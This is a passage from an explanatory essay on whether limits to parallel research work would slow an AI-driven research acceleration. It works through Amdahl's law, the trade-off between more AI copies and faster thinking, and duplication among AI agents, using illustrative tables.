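The reconstruction above has a sharp limit, but λ could also decline little by little. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, includes an equation that shows what might happen then:

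dA/dt = A ln A

The growth rate here is ln A, so each doubling of A adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it by a fixed factor. If β is constant and research input is proportional to A, this is equivalent to a λ of β + 1/ln A, which falls towards β but never reaches it. The ratio r is therefore always above 1 and growth accelerates forever, yet A never becomes infinite in finite time, as it would with a constant λ and the same starting values.

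Cunningham, Trammell and colleagues don't assume that λ and β are constant. Their condition for acceleration uses the parameters' values at one moment, so meeting it today doesn't guarantee meeting it next year. They expect that AI progress may come in temporary spurts. For instance, agents might quickly improve the code that runs calculations on chips, but if that code already achieves half of the possible speed, they can at most double its speed.

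### Why history can't reveal the limit

If a restaurant kitchen has never had more than four cooks working at once, we couldn't tell from its records whether it has room for five cooks or fifty, because the results would have been the same in either case. This is true even if the records let us measure very precisely how much each additional cook contributed.

If M was always larger than I, the records of past research have the same gap, since they show only that M was at least as large as the research input people used. Trammell thinks this is roughly what happened, because parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough for a shortage of researchers to matter more than the limit on parallel work. Data on many firms or countries wouldn't help either, unless some had reached that limit.

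A gradual limit would affect the data earlier, but the effect could be too small to detect. Suppose that effective input E follows 1/E = 1/I + 1/M, so that extra researchers become less useful as I approaches M, and that λ would be 0.5 without any limit.

| Research input as a share of M | λ that an economist would measure |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.495 |
| 10% | 0.45 |
| 100% | 0.25 |
| 1,000% | 0.05 |

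The standard error for Stockfish was about 0.08, so data of that quality couldn't distinguish the first two rows from a constant λ of 0.5. But if research input then rose a thousandfold, from 1% of M to 1,000%, progress would become about 10 times as fast, whereas a constant λ implies 32 times.

Experiments with teams of agents could deliberately increase research input past the limit. In Hambardzumyan and colleagues' machine-learning competitions, eight agents did about as well as four, which may already show such a limit. But the results were noisy, and the agents may have been close to the best possible scores.

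### Steps that have to wait

One reason for a limit is that some work can't start until other work has finished. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical paper on how much human effort AI-assisted work requires, builds on a rule from computing called Amdahl's law. If a share s of a job has to happen in sequence and the rest can be split among N workers, the job gets done faster by a factor of

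1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

The table shows what happens when only 5% of the work has to happen in sequence.

| Workers | Speed compared with one worker | Gain from doubling the workers | λ over that doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.93 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 49% | 0.57 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 9% | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 1% | 0.01 |

No number of workers can finish the job more than 20 times as fast as one worker could. Someone who measured λ by adding a second worker would get 0.93 and conclude that there was hardly any waste.

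But research isn't a single job of fixed size. *The Novelty Bottleneck* also mentions Gustafson's law, which assumes that people use extra computing power to tackle bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. A larger research workforce could likewise pursue more questions at once. This would help as long as answers to the additional questions also improved the technology and didn't depend on answers nobody had yet.

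In AI research, training runs and experiments include calculations that depend on the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments to run side by side, but Trammell points out that shortening each experiment requires a technological advance, such as faster chips. He also argues that researchers can't try every possible version of a model at once and keep the best. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, storing all the versions would require a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

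### More copies or faster thinking?

Thinking faster speeds up the steps that must happen in sequence as well as the rest. If every worker in the Amdahl example thought 30 times as fast, and the job were all thinking, it would take a thirtieth of the time regardless of the number of workers. A 900-fold increase in the total labor of an automated workforce could therefore have very different effects, depending on how much of it comes from copies and how much from speed.

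Forethought's rough estimate of the initial jump takes this into account. In its formula, the pace of progress is proportional to

(copies^λ × speed)^α

With a λ of 0.6 and an α of 0.5, 30 times as many copies thinking 30 times as fast give Forethought's 15-fold speed-up. Speed contributes more than the extra copies because λ doesn't apply to speed. The table applies the same formula to other combinations of copies and speed that multiply labour by 900. The last column adds a limit like Trammell's by assuming that only the first tenfold increase in copies is useful.

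| Increase in copies | Increase in speed of thought | Pace of progress | Pace if only ten times as many copies are useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | none | 7.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 90 | 10 | 12 times | 6.3 times |
| 30 | 30 | 15 times | 11 times |
| 10 | 90 | 19 times | 19 times |
| none | 900 | 30 times | 30 times |

If the whole increase is parallel, the speed-up without a limit is about half of Forethought's figure. With a limit, it is less than a fifth of what Forethought's mix would give under the same limit. Forecasters who report only the total amount of AI labour leave out how much of the increase is parallel, which greatly affects the speed-up.

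The formula assumes that researchers can compensate for a fixed supply of compute by thinking more about each experiment. If they can't, faster researchers will spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Suppose a project takes one month of thinking and one month of training a model. Researchers who think 30 times as fast would still need just over a month, so the project would go only 1.9 times as fast. Chan and colleagues report that training runs for the most advanced models can take three months or more. They suggest that developers might get around this by repeatedly improving an existing model after its initial training, but it is unclear how far a model can be improved this way.

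The mix could also shift towards copies as software improves. Forethought cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that a millionfold increase in effective training compute might provide 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking only four times as fast. Under Forethought's formula, this would make the pace 16 times faster, or only four times faster if just ten times as many copies were useful. Neither figure accounts for the considerably greater capability of the AI researchers in Greenblatt's estimate. Better judgement about which experiments to run could make up for some of the loss, because it doesn't require more researchers to work at once.

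Forethought's main simulation has no separate term for speed and applies the same diminishing returns to all growth in AI labour after the initial jump. It may therefore underestimate the effect of any later gains in speed and, because λ never falls, overestimate the effect of adding more copies.

### Would AI researchers duplicate less than people?

There are good reasons to expect less duplication among AI researchers. Human scientists often learn about a rival's failed experiment years later, if at all, while a company's agents could search every experiment log as soon as it was written. New copies of an agent can also start with everything an experienced colleague knows. Communication within large human teams takes a lot of effort. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Brooks's law, under which the effort rises with the square of the team's size, because 30 people can form 435 pairs and 900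 people about 405,000.

Forethought guesses that better coordination could make large groups of AI systems 3 to 10 times as effective. The systems might exchange their internal representations directly instead of putting everything into words. This is one of several rough guesses about how far AI could surpass human learning, and it isn't based on measurements.

A company can also decide what all its agents work on. Trammell adds that the agents presumably won't be tempted to leave and found competitors, as human researchers are, and that in some economic models this would speed up progress enormously. But if several AI companies race for the same discoveries and keep their results secret, their agents will repeat one another's work, however well each company coordinates its own agents.

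The main reason to expect more duplication is that copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper about hardware research, warns that separate research efforts risk rediscovering the same innovations in parallel. It also predicts that, for now, competing teams will often solve the same problem in different ways, and that combining their solutions could be worthwhile.

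A calculation shows how coordination and similarity interact. Suppose a field currently has 100 promising directions, and each needs only one agent. A manager could assign agents to different directions, or the agents could choose at random without knowing the others' choices. In the last column, the agents are so alike that half of their choices fall on the same five directions.

| Agents | Directions explored with a manager | With independent, evenly spread choices | With similar choices |
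|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.6 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 63 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 |

If someone has listed the research directions, a manager who can keep track of all the agents can assign them different ones, so their similarity does no harm. But if the agents also have to think of the directions themselves, and they all think of the same five, dividing up the work won't add new ones.

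The calculation also shows why λ alone doesn't measure how well a group avoids duplication. Between 10 and 100 agents, λ is 1 with a manager, 0.82 with evenly spread choices and 0.73 with similar choices. Between 100 and 1,000 agents, the order reverses. λ is 0 with a manager, because the first hundred agents have already covered everything, about 0.2 with evenly spread choices and about 0.35 with similar choices. The group with similar choices duplicates the most work, but it now has the highest λ because it has the most left to explore.

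The experiments with AI agents support both sides. Teams did much better when they shared results, but even different models tended to find similar improvements. None of these experiments compared duplication among agents with that among equally large groups of people working on the same problem.

Even if agents coordinate much better than people, this may be a one-time gain. Suppose automation raised the limit on how many researchers could usefully work at once to ten times the number available, and the limit then stayed fixed. If the number of copies doubled every 4.5 months, as fast as training efficiency has recently improved, they would reach the limit after about 15 months.
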